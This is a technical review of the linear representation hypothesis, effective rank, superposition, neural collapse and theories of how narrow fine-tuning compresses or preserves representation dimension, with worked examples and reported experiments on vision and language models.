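In experiments, the clearest linear features and the most effective steering mostly appear in the middle layers, while several known non-linear representations, including the helices for numbers, come from the last layer. The survey lists this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

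## Whether a linearly represented feature must carry much of the variance

The linear representation hypothesis does not imply that a model has lost features in a layer when fine-tuning lowers that layer's effective rank. A linear probe can read a feature from any direction along which the activations track it, whether that direction holds almost all of the variance or almost none. Linearity and compression are therefore separate properties, and a representation can have either one without the other.

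### Rescaling a representation

Suppose that a layer has two coordinates and encodes two uncorrelated features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with variance 1, so that the activation is $h=(z_1,z_2)$. Each coordinate holds half of the variance, and the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2. Now multiply the first coordinate by 100:

$$h'=(100\,z_1,\ z_2).$$

The first coordinate now has a variance of 10,000 and holds 99.99% of the total. The participation ratio falls to 1.0002 and the effective rank to 1.001, so by both measures the representation is almost one-dimensional. Linear probes can still recover both features exactly. The probe for $z_2$ is unchanged, and the probe for $z_1$ has its old weight divided by 100.

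The same holds for any invertible matrix $A$ if the probe's weights change from $w$ to $A^{-\top}w$. A suitable $A$ can turn any spectrum without zero eigenvalues into any other. For instance, it can make all the shares of variance equal or put 99.99% of the variance on a single component.

Exact rank is the exception, because no invertible map can change it. If the second coordinate is multiplied by zero, no later layer can restore $z_2$. Effective rank can fall both when a feature has only become faint and when it has disappeared.

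In practice, features that carry little variance are also harder to find. Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on large weights, and a probe needs large weights to read a direction with little variance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* notes that, under such a penalty, the exact equivalence holds only for rotations, reflections and shifts. Noise also makes these features harder to find, because the same amount of noise hides a weak signal sooner than a strong one.

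### Which changes of coordinates count

Whether $h$ and $h'$ are "the same representation" depends on which transformations one is willing to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that every claim about a representation should state this set of transformations, which mathematicians call a group. It compares three groups, each contained in the one before:

| Allowed transformations | Quantities that stay the same |
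|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible matrix, plus a shift | exact rank, the subspace that the centred activations span |
| Similarity: rotations, reflections, shifts and one common scale factor | effective rank, participation ratio, intrinsic dimension estimated from neighbour distances, angles |
| Isometry: the same without the scale factor | lengths, distances, the size of a steering intervention |

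The usual formulations of the linear representation hypothesis hold under any affine transformation of the representations, but the measures of compression can change, because principal component analysis needs a fixed notion of length to rank directions by variance. Claims about linear features and claims about effective rank therefore rest on different assumptions, and evidence for one does not support the other.

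Always allowing every affine map may not settle the matter, because it can make the comparison uninformative. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that if a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are sampled inputs, a similarity measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations.

An attention layer compares tokens through dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. Multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the key weights by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves every dot product unchanged, and therefore the model's output too. But it can change the spectrum of the keys almost arbitrarily, so their effective rank depends on the particular weights, not just the function the model computes. Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, allows fewer such changes but still enough to alter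 the spectrum. This kind of change does not affect the hidden states that pass from layer to layer.

The last layer has the same freedom, which is why Park, Choe and Veitch had to choose an inner product. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have very different effective ranks in that layer. *All or None* (2024) adds that the representations of two such models can differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that they have the same number of coordinates and meet a diversity condition (roughly, that each model's vectors vary enough to span the space).

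One objection is that training produces a specific set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this, but adds that researchers must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before they generalise from it. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning are somewhat easier to defend, because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and hence the same coordinates. A fall in effective rank is then a real change in that model's geometry, though later layers may compensate for it.

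### More features than dimensions

Rescaling shows that a feature can keep its own direction and lose its variance. With superposition, features don't need separate dimensions either. Suppose three features, each either on or off, are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. The activation is the sum of the vectors for the features that are on, and each probe takes its dot product with one vector. If only the first feature is on, the probes read 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. If the first two are on, they read 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$. A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer whenever at most two features are on. But if all three are on, the vectors cancel, so the activation is the same as when all three are off.

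The example works only because few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how far this can go. The result, published in February 2026, rests on these assumptions:

- The activation is exactly a sum $h=\sum_i z_i a_i$ over $m$ features, where $a_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$.
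- At most $k$ features are non-zero on any input, and their values lie between $-1$ and 1.
- A linear probe $b_i$ must recover every feature to within an error $\varepsilon$ on every such input.

Under these conditions, a number of dimensions $d$ proportional to $k^2\log m$ is enough for a fixed error. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound, proportional to $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$. With non-linear decoding, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, so requiring linear probes makes the number of dimensions needed grow with the square of the number of active features.

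The first bound follows from choosing each $a_i$ at random, with entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and using the same vector as the probe. Every vector then has length 1, and with high probability every dot product between two different vectors is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. At most $k$ active features can interfere with a reading, so the total error stays below $\varepsilon$.

With the constants from this proof, about 2,000 dimensions are enough for a million on-off features if at most three are active at once and the error must stay below 0.5. Under the same conditions, a billion features need only about 3,000 dimensions. Allowing six active features instead of three raises the requirement for a million features to about 8,200 dimensions.

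If the million features are equally variable and nearly uncorrelated, each of them accounts for about a millionth of the variance, and a linear probe can still read every one. In this arrangement the variance is spread over all the dimensions. But the same paper contains a construction that, with a small extra assumption, gives a compressed version. It adds a common vector $\lambda a^*$ to every representation direction and a different common vector $\lambda b^*$ to every probe, with $a^*$ and $b^*$ nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else. The activation becomes

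$$h=\sum_i z_i c_i+\lambda\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)a^*,$$

where the $c_i$ are the original random vectors. With $\lambda=3$ and uncorrelated features of equal variance, about 90% of the variance lies along $a^*$, and the participation ratio is about 1.2. The probes still work, although the number of dimensions that the proof requires grows by a factor of 256. So a representation can hold far more features than dimensions, keep all of them linearly readable and still look almost one-dimensional.

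The construction needs long vectors. The paper shows that if every representation and probe vector has a length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's representation and probe vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

These results show that such densities are possible, but not that trained models reach them. They also concern only storage. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Adler and Shavit proved that computing $m'$ new features in superposition requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons for a broad class of tasks, which is much more than storage requires. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that bounds that seem to conflict often apply to different settings, such as different kinds of decoder.

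### Low-variance features in trained networks

Ordinary training produces the same mismatch between variance and use. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd or even number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both perfectly and output both through a linear readout from the same layer.

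The researchers measured how strongly a layer represents a feature by predicting the activations from the feature and recording the share of variance explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, put this share at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, with no clear trace of the hard one.

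Although the direction for the hard feature carried little of the variance, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer for that feature by pushing the activations along it, without changing the answer for the easy feature. The push could be much smaller than the one needed for the easy feature, as one would expect if the hard feature's two values lie close together.

A feature's share of the variance also depended on how the network had learned it. Features present in 10% of the training examples had smaller shares than equally difficult ones present in 50%, despite perfect accuracy on both. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easy one. In fine-tuning, a model learns some features long before others, so a feature's variance may partly reflect the order of training. Easier features did not always carry more variance. In ResNets, a type of image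 network, shape carried more than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

### Linear world models and reverse R²

The most direct study of the question is by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They define a strong form of linear representation in which the chosen features must also dominate the variance. Let $z$ be a set of factors that generate the inputs, such as the positions of objects in an image, and let $\tilde z$ be the same factors after a linear change that makes them uncorrelated with variance 1. A model $f$ is a linear world model of $z$ if

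$$f(x)=W\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),\qquad \mathbb E\big[\lVert\varepsilon(x)\rVert^2\big]\le\sigma^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the factors. The term $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the variance that the factors account for, so $\sigma^2$ limits the ratio of all other variance to it. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, for example, the factors account for at least 91% of the variance.

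A successful probe does not establish this, because probes also succeed on untrained networks if these are wide enough. The reason is that a sufficiently smooth factor can be written as a weighted average over all the random functions that a network's initial weights could produce. A probe on $d$ random functions approximates that average, much as a sample approximates a population mean. For $k$ factors, the expected squared error is at most

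$$\frac{kK^2R^2}{d},$$

where $K$ bounds the size of the random functions and $R$ measures how difficult the factors are to build from them. The error shrinks as the network becomes wider, although the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen and colleagues call this case a kernel machine: the factors are linearly readable, but most of the variance belongs to a large curved structure around them.

To distinguish the two cases, they reverse the probe and predict the activations from the factors:

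$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert f(x)-W_{\text{rev}}z(x)-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert f(x)-\mathbb E f\rVert^2}.$$

This is the share of variance that Lampinen and colleagues measured, extended to several factors. In the rescaled example at the start of this section, $z_2$ has an ordinary (forward) $R^2$ of 1 but a reverse $R^2$ of 0.0001.

Reverse $R^2$ has a ceiling, since $r$ independent factors can account for at most the variance of the first $r$ principal components:

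$$R^2_{\text{rev}}\le C_r=\frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

In the earlier worked example, one component accounts for half of the variance, so no single factor can score above 0.5. Dividing by $C_r$ makes models with different spectra easier to compare.

Spectral concentration measures whether the factors line up with the leading components, regardless of how much variance those components hold. To compute it, one rescales each of the first $r$ components to variance 1 and then calculates reverse $R^2$. The last test is to train a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and apply it under another. A linear world model scores high on all of these measures, but high scores do not prove that a model is one.

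### Weight decay changes the spectrum at equal accuracy

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures on a simulation with two factors, drawn uniformly from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled the factors, and a small non-linear network received only the scrambled values. Training taught it to report the factors through a linear readout, either with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or without it. The results at a width of 1,024 were:

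| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Variance in the top two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 99.57% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | about 80% |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | about 25% |

A probe decodes the factors equally well from all three networks, but their variance spectra differ greatly. In the network trained with weight decay, two components account for nearly all the variance, while in the untrained network the variance declines smoothly over hundreds of components.

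The researchers propose that a readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. If a direction shrinks by a factor of 100, the weight must grow 100-fold and its square 10,000-fold. Weight decay penalizes the squared weight, so in their account training moves the factors into the leading directions. The simulation is consistent with this, but it applied the penalty to all of the network's weights, so it does not isolate the readout's role. Weight decay is also only one of several proposed causes of compression.

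Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, report that the gap between easy and hard features generally persists under weight decay. The two findings are compatible because weight decay in the simulation removed variance unrelated to the task, and removing that variance need not make the features the task requires equally strong.

Spectral concentration was less reliable here than reverse $R^2$. In the untrained network, spectral concentration rose with width, from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, so it only partly separates trained from untrained models when the networks are wide.

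### Pretrained vision models

The next test used DINOv3-B/16, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabeled images that produces 768 numbers per image. The test images were generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions gave 12 known factors, and each layout was drawn in two styles. Linear probes recovered the positions with a forward $R^2$ of 0.88. Reverse $R^2$ was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained model with the same architecture.

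The factors therefore account for less than a fifth of the model's variance, even though a probe can read them well. For one of the two styles, the ceiling was 0.609 and the model reached about a third of it, so the ceiling does not explain the low share. But pretraining did move the factors towards the leading components. In the same style, the first 17 components contained 90% of the variance that the factors could predict, compared with the first 55 to 59 components in untrained copies.

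In larger models, the factors were easier to decode but accounted for less of the variance. From the small to the large version of DINOv3, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Reverse $R^2$ also fell as a share of its ceiling, from 0.38 to 0.26. A plausible reason is that a general-purpose model has to represent much besides the positions of a few objects, and a larger model can represent more of this other information.

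On other images, untrained networks were often more compressed than trained ones. The table compares DINOv3-B/16 with untrained copies on simple shapes (dSprites), rendered 3D objects (3D Shapes) and photographs of faces (CelebA).

| Images | Model | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | pretrained | 0.42 | 0.09 | 4.4 |
| dSprites | untrained | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
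| 3D Shapes | pretrained | 0.96 | 0.11 | 8.7 |
| 3D Shapes | untrained | 0.96 | 0.67 | 3.8 |
| CelebA | pretrained | 0.39 | 0.17 | 48.2 |
| CelebA | untrained | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2.5 |

On 3D Shapes, probes did equally well on both models, although the pretrained model had more than twice the participation ratio of the other. On dSprites and CelebA, probes recovered less from the more compressed representation. A low participation ratio is therefore not evidence that a model has organised its activations around useful features. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that an untrained network whose representation stays close to its input can score highly on reverse $R^2$ when a few simple factors determine most of the pixels.

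A probe's score also depends on how the probe is fitted. On the cartoon scenes, the untrained model's features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained model's. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the untrained model reached a forward $R^2$ of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 0.66. Fine-tuning that shrinks the variance along some directions could likewise lower a probe's score without removing information.

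Reverse $R^2$ also depends on which factors the researcher chooses and how they encode them. On 3D Shapes, encoding every factor as a plain ordered number turned the pretrained model's large deficit into a small advantage. Curved features are especially sensitive to the encoding. If a representation contains only seven equally spaced points on a circle, one for each day of the week, its reverse $R^2$ is 0.33 when the days are numbered 0 to 6 and 1 when each day is given as a sine and a cosine. Features on sparse or low-variance directions, including those in superposition, also score low, so a low score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen factors.

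The study's pretrained models are all vision encoders, and its simulation used a supervised task, whereas DINOv3's training was not supervised. Kutluozen and colleagues propose applying the same measures to language models, including to the published probes for Othello boards. They also expect steering to become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs when a representation scores low, but have not yet tested this.

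## Theoretical reasons for narrow training to reduce or preserve dimension

The simplest reason to expect narrow training to compress a representation is that a narrow task asks for few numbers. Suppose that the answer consists of $k$ numbers and that a linear readout computes them from the activation at the last layer:

$$y=Wh+b,$$

where $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns. Adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes the answer only if $Wu\neq0$, so the activation can vary in at least $d-k$ independent directions without any effect. The task therefore needs at most $k$ directions. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" needs just one, because only the difference between the two scores matters.

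The model may use many more directions than the task needs, and the unneeded directions could account for most of the variance or none of it. Compression occurs only if training reduces the variance along the unneeded directions or increases the variance along the needed ones enough to outweigh it.

The argument also applies only to the layer that the readout acts on. For instance, a network can report whether an odd or even number of four inputs are on with a single number, but it has to represent all four inputs somewhere before it can compute that number. OthelloGPT likewise represents the whole board to predict legal moves.

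### Neural collapse

Long training of image classifiers does remove variance from the unneeded directions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, combined three network architectures with seven image datasets and trained 480 models in total, most of them to find good learning rates. They continued training after the models classified practically all training images correctly (99.6% for ImageNet and 99.9% for the other datasets). During this period, four changes occurred together at the last layer:

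- The activations of each class converged on their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approached $-1/(C-1)$, the widest equal spacing possible.
- The readout weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

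The dimension follows from the first two changes. The covariance matrix of the activations is the sum of a part between classes and a part within classes:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_B+\Sigma_W,\qquad \Sigma_W\to0.$$

Only the variation between the $C$ class means remains. If each class has the same number of examples, the centred means sum to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. Because the means are equally spaced, the variance is spread evenly over these dimensions, so the participation ratio and effective rank both approach $C-1$.

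*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses in its review of the phenomenon that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero.

The measures of dimension respond to partial collapse in different ways. Suppose that two classes differ along one direction and that the variation within the classes spreads evenly over 500 others:

| Variance within classes, relative to variance between them | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
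|---|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 86 | 372 |
| equal | 4 | 45 |
| one tenth | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The middle row is the spectrum from the worked example in the first section. The exact rank is 501 in all three rows, so a large fall in the soft counts does not mean variation within classes has disappeared.

Papyan and colleagues observed collapse in activations on the training images, using networks trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. Their datasets had equally many examples per class, and the last layer had at least as many coordinates as there were classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding but reports that the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset did not collapse on test images. Low dimension on the fine-tuning data therefore does not necessarily carry over to new examples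 of the same task.

### Why next-token prediction is different

Next-token prediction is also a form of classification, with one class per token, but it does not meet these conditions. Equally spaced means for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, far more than the several hundred to several thousand that activations usually have. Some tokens are also far more common than others. The same text can continue in several ways, so a model cannot reach zero error on a large and varied corpus. Two texts that happen to have the same next token may also differ in how likely the alternatives are, in which case the model can predict better by keeping their activations apart. A later section discusses Li and colleagues' toy model of cross-entropy training under such conditions.

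Some kinds of narrow fine-tuning restore the conditions for neural collapse. If a developer trains a language model to label reviews as positive or negative, with equally many of each and repeated passes over the data, the task has two classes and the model can memorise the answers. Neural collapse then suggests that one direction will dominate the last layer at the position where the model gives its answer. Fine-tuning on documents about one subject is different, because the model still has to predict thousands of different tokens at many positions.

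### Reshaping features or leaving them nearly fixed

A network can learn a task by reshaping its features (the rich regime) or by learning a new combination of features that barely change (the lazy regime). Which regime occurs depends partly on the size of the initial weights.

For example, take a network with 1,000 uncorrelated inputs $x_i$ of equal variance. Each hidden coordinate is $w_ix_i$, and the output is $\sum_i v_iw_ix_i$. Suppose the task requires the product $v_iw_i$ to rise by 1 for ten of the inputs, and $v_i$ and $w_i$ start equal.

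- If all weights start at 10, each of the ten products has to rise from 100 to 101. The hidden weights grow from 10 to 10.05, which raises the variance of those coordinates by 1%. The participation ratio of the hidden layer stays at about 1,000.
- If all weights start at 0.1, the products have to rise from 0.01 to 1.01. The hidden weights grow to about 1.005 and the variance of the ten coordinates rises 101-fold. The participation ratio falls to about 39.

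Both networks learned the same change in output, but only the one with small weights compressed its representation. In the lazy regime, the hidden activations on any given input hardly change, so their spectrum hardly changes either. Reshaping the activations makes compression possible but does not guarantee it. If the task had used all 1,000 inputs equally, all the hidden weights would have grown together and the participation ratio would have stayed at 1,000.

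The regimes also lead to different solutions when more than one fits the data. In networks of this kind, lazy training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and rich training finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the only constraint is $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$, the lazy solution is $(0.8,\,0.4)$, which uses both inputs, and the rich solution is $(1,\,0)$, which uses only the first.

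### A theory of pretraining followed by fine-tuning

In February 2026, Anguita and colleagues extended this analysis to networks that learn two tasks in succession. Their model is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own hidden weights and output weights:

$$f(x)=\beta^\top x,\qquad \beta=v^+\circ w^+-v^-\circ w^-,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The separate positive and negative paths allow the network to start from $\beta=0$. It trains on the pretraining task until the error is zero, resets its output weights to a fixed size $\gamma$ and then trains on the second task, again to zero error.

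Among all the solutions that fit the second task, fine-tuning selects the one with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q(\beta_d)$, where

$$q(\beta_d)=\frac{a_d}{4}\Big(1-\sqrt{1+\zeta^2}+\zeta\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\,\zeta\Big),\qquad \zeta=\frac{2\beta_d}{a_d}.$$

The quantity $a_d$ describes the result of pretraining for input $d$. For very small initial weights and $\gamma=0$, it is $2(1+r)|\beta_d^{\text{PT}}|$, where $\beta_d^{\text{PT}}$ is the pretrained coefficient. The relative scale $r$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, is negative if the output weights were larger than the hidden weights at the start of pretraining and positive if they were smaller.

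The penalty on using a feature is smaller if the pretrained network already used it. With $r=0$, the penalty for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is about 0.23 if the pretrained coefficient was also 1, and about 3.3 if it was 0.001. The penalty is approximately $\beta_d^2/(2a_d)$ when $a_d$ is large, which favours many small coefficients, and nearly proportional to $|\beta_d|$ when $a_d$ is small, which favours a few large ones.

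Two exponents summarise this behaviour. The $\ell$-order is the power of the fine-tuned coefficient with which the penalty grows, and a value of 1 favours sparse solutions. Pretraining dependence is the corresponding power of the pretrained coefficient, so at $-1$, doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the penalty. They define four regimes:

| Regime | $\ell$-order | Pretraining dependence | Example of settings |
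|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | $r$ near $-1$, $\gamma$ near 0 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | $-1$ | $r$ near 1, very small initial weights |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | very large initial weights or $\gamma$ |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | intermediate $r$, small initial weights and $\gamma$ |

No setting can combine full sparsity with full reuse, because the two exponents always sum to between 1 and 2. With very small initial weights, $\gamma=0$ and both coefficients equal to 1, the exponents are 1.89 and $-0.89$ for $r=0$, and 1.43 and $-0.43$ for $r=-0.9$. Lowering $r$ therefore strengthens the preference for few features and weakens the preference for old ones.

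The best regime depends on the task. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, the pretraining task used about 500 of them. Lowering $r$ improved generalisation when the second task used about 50 of those 500, but worsened it when the second task used all 500.

In the rich regime that depends on pretraining, the participation ratio should fall during fine-tuning, and nearly all the surviving directions should come from the pretrained representation. Anguita and colleagues test whether these directions are inherited using the effective number of shared dimensions, a soft count of the principal components that two representations have in common. If they are, this number should roughly equal the participation ratio after fine-tuning. This pattern follows intuitively if fine-tuning selects a subset of old features, but the theorem about the penalty does not establish it for deep networks.

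### Tests on image networks

To test the prediction, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 49,000 images from 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 until the loss reached 0.01, then fine-tuned it on the other two classes to a loss of 0.0001. They used 500 samples to compare the representations. In separate experiments, they reduced the scale of the earlier layers, all the weights, or the final classification layer. Each change produced the predicted signature in the last layer, to varying degrees. The paper plots the participation ratios without listing their values, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with other results.

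Smaller early layers also improved generalisation with a split of 60 and 40 classes, and with photographs of house numbers as the fine-tuning data. However, the individual settings did not always rank in the same order, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. A small transformer trained on modular arithmetic also generalised better with smaller initial embedding weights, but the results reported for that experiment cover error, not dimension.

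Neural collapse could also explain the fall in the participation ratio. Fine-tuning on two classes to a very low loss comes close to the conditions for neural collapse, which would reduce the last layer to about one dimension. The inheritance of directions is better evidence for this theory in particular, because neural collapse does not specify where the surviving direction comes from.

In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 CIFAR-100 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two. The ResNet showed the signature only when they scaled down its weights before fine-tuning. A vision transformer appeared to show it at its ordinary scale, and scaling down its weights reduced the number of shared dimensions. The same narrow task can therefore compress one pretrained network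 much more than another, and the theory of shallow networks does not explain this difference between architectures.

### Equal outputs from different representations

Good performance on a task does not require compression. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for two-layer linear networks, where $\hat y=W_2W_1x$ and the hidden activation is $W_1x$. As in the rescaling examples of the previous section, the output weights can compensate for any invertible change to the hidden layer. The hidden layer can also carry inputs irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights ignore them or cancel their effect.

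For example, suppose a network receives 100 uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and must output the first one. One solution passes only that input to the hidden layer, which then has a participation ratio of 1. Another produces the same output by copying all 100 inputs to the hidden layer and reading out the first, which gives a participation ratio of 100.

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine all the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer, and task-agnostic if these similarities depend on the particular weights. They prove that two kinds of solution are always task-specific:

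- Minimum weight norm: the solution minimises $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared weights.
- Minimum representation norm: the solution minimises $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs.

In both cases, the rank of the hidden representation on the training data equals the number of independent outputs the network must produce. The participation ratio can be lower than this rank. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the hidden variances in the minimum-weight-norm solution equal the singular values of the map from inputs to outputs. For a task with two independent outputs and singular values of 100 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.02.

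Robustness to random changes in the weights selects for task-specific solutions, because only solutions with the minimum representation norm minimise the expected error under such changes. Extra hidden activity makes the output more sensitive to errors in the weights applied to it. Neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to input noise selects for task-specific solutions.

Non-linear networks can also keep the same predictions while their internal representations change. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden activations on 1,024 images until a plot of the activations formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. They also enlarged trained networks without changing their outputs at all, for instance by adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Ordinary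 training may not find such solutions, however. In these experiments, training from small weights produced task-specific representations.

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, which may already carry much that the new task does not need. In the linear network, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the first layer by

$$\Delta W_1=-\eta\,W_2^\top(\hat y-y)\,x^\top.$$

If activity along a hidden direction $u$ does not affect the output, so that $W_2u=0$, then $u^\top\Delta W_1=0$ and the gradient step leaves that activity unchanged. Weight decay shrinks it, but perhaps only slightly in a short run. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-10^{-6}$ at each step, which shrinks them by about 1% over 10,000 steps. The minimum-norm solution may therefore be a poor approximation of the weights at the end of a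 short fine-tuning run, even though weight decay produced strong compression in the previous section's simulation, where the network was trained from scratch.

### The variables a specialist needs

A general-purpose model might be easy to compress because it represents more than any one task requires. Zheng, Feng and colleagues examined this idea in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (May 2026) by asking which hidden variables a model can recover from unlimited data. In their framework, an invertible function turns the hidden variables $s$ into observations, and each task depends on some of these variables. Planning a car's route, for example, depends on the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not on their colours.

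Zheng and colleagues prove that, without further constraints, a model that reproduces the observations links each task to at least as many variables as the task truly depends on. The proof assumes, among other things, that the task's dependence on its variables varies enough across inputs. The result concerns only the number of variables, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as recovering a superset of the needed ones. They acknowledge that the model may still mix relevant variables with irrelevant ones or miss some that it needs.

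Their second theorem adds a sparsity constraint on the links between variables and tasks. Under this constraint, the variables the model links to a task are an invertible function of only those the task needs. In simulations where one fifth of the variables were relevant, a model with a sparsity penalty recovered those variables well and kept them separate from the rest. Without the penalty, edits that added glasses, a hat or a tie to generated pictures of cats also changed irrelevant properties such as colour.

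This result supports the idea that specialisation can isolate a smaller set of variables, but it does not predict compression of the whole representation. The constraint removes links between variables and tasks, but the model must still reproduce the full observations, so it must keep the irrelevant variables. A model could stop using car colour for planning and still represent it. Like the number of features, the number of variables does not determine the participation ratio. Standard fine-tuning also lacks this sparsity constraint.

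### What the theories predict for fine-tuned models

Compression should be strongest in the last layer, at the positions where the model produces its answer. Earlier layers may keep their dimension, or gain some if the task requires intermediate calculations. The time-series model of Roger and colleagues partly fits this pattern, because its effective rank fell in the late layers and rose in the middle ones. The rank also fell in the early layers, which none of these theories specifically predicts.

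The objective and the number of task variables should determine how far the dimension can fall. One could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of one model to sort the same texts into 2, 10 or 50 categories. If neural collapse occurs, the participation ratio at the answer position should approach 1, 9 and 49, respectively, as training continues after the training error reaches zero. Next-token training on a narrow set of documents has no comparable limit.

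Longer training with weight decay towards zero should increase compression, at least in directions the task does not use. Decay towards the pretrained weights, which Anguita and colleagues used in one of their ResNet tests, should preserve more of the original representation. Larger weights at the start of fine-tuning should also preserve dimension by keeping the network closer to the lazy regime.

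The kind of regularisation matters even more for inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. In the linear theory of Braun and colleagues, the minimum-weight-norm solution does not respond to input directions that never appeared in training, so its representations of unfamiliar inputs can have a very low dimension. The minimum-representation-norm solution leaves the response to those directions unconstrained. The two solutions can therefore look equally compressed on the fine-tuning data but very different on other text.

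## Experiments comparing a model before and after narrow fine-tuning

In the two fine-tuning experiments from the first section, the dimension for text outside the training domain hardly changed in RoBERTa but fell sharply in Qwen3-0.6B. In other experiments, on larger language models and on encoders for brain scans, fine-tuning sometimes left the dimension almost unchanged or raised it.

### RoBERTa and GPT-2: a fall on the training domain only

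In its review of earlier work, *Less is More* cites Ethayarajh (2019) and Cai and colleagues (2021), who found clusters and low-dimensional structure in the activations of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and similar models. Much of that work asked whether activations are isotropic, that is, point equally in all directions. Isotropy is different from dimension. A common test of isotropy is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations, which is high whenever all activations share a large mean. The covariance matrix subtracts that mean, so a model can fail the test and still spread its variance over many directions.

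The RoBERTa experiment in *Less is More* measured dimension. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of written dialogues between people on several topics. They used RoBERTa's pretraining task, predicting hidden tokens, and hid 15% of the tokens. They made five passes over the data in batches of 8, or 6,250 updates.

After fine-tuning, the local TwoNN estimates at the last layer fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues, but differed by only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia. If the estimates were normally distributed with the same spread in both models, a difference of 1.19 would put 88% of the original model's tokens above the fine-tuned model's average. A difference of 0.10 would put 54% above it, compared with 50% if there were no change. In the original model, the middle half of the estimates on MultiWOZ lay between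 about 5.5 and 8, so the fall on dialogues was probably around two dimensions.

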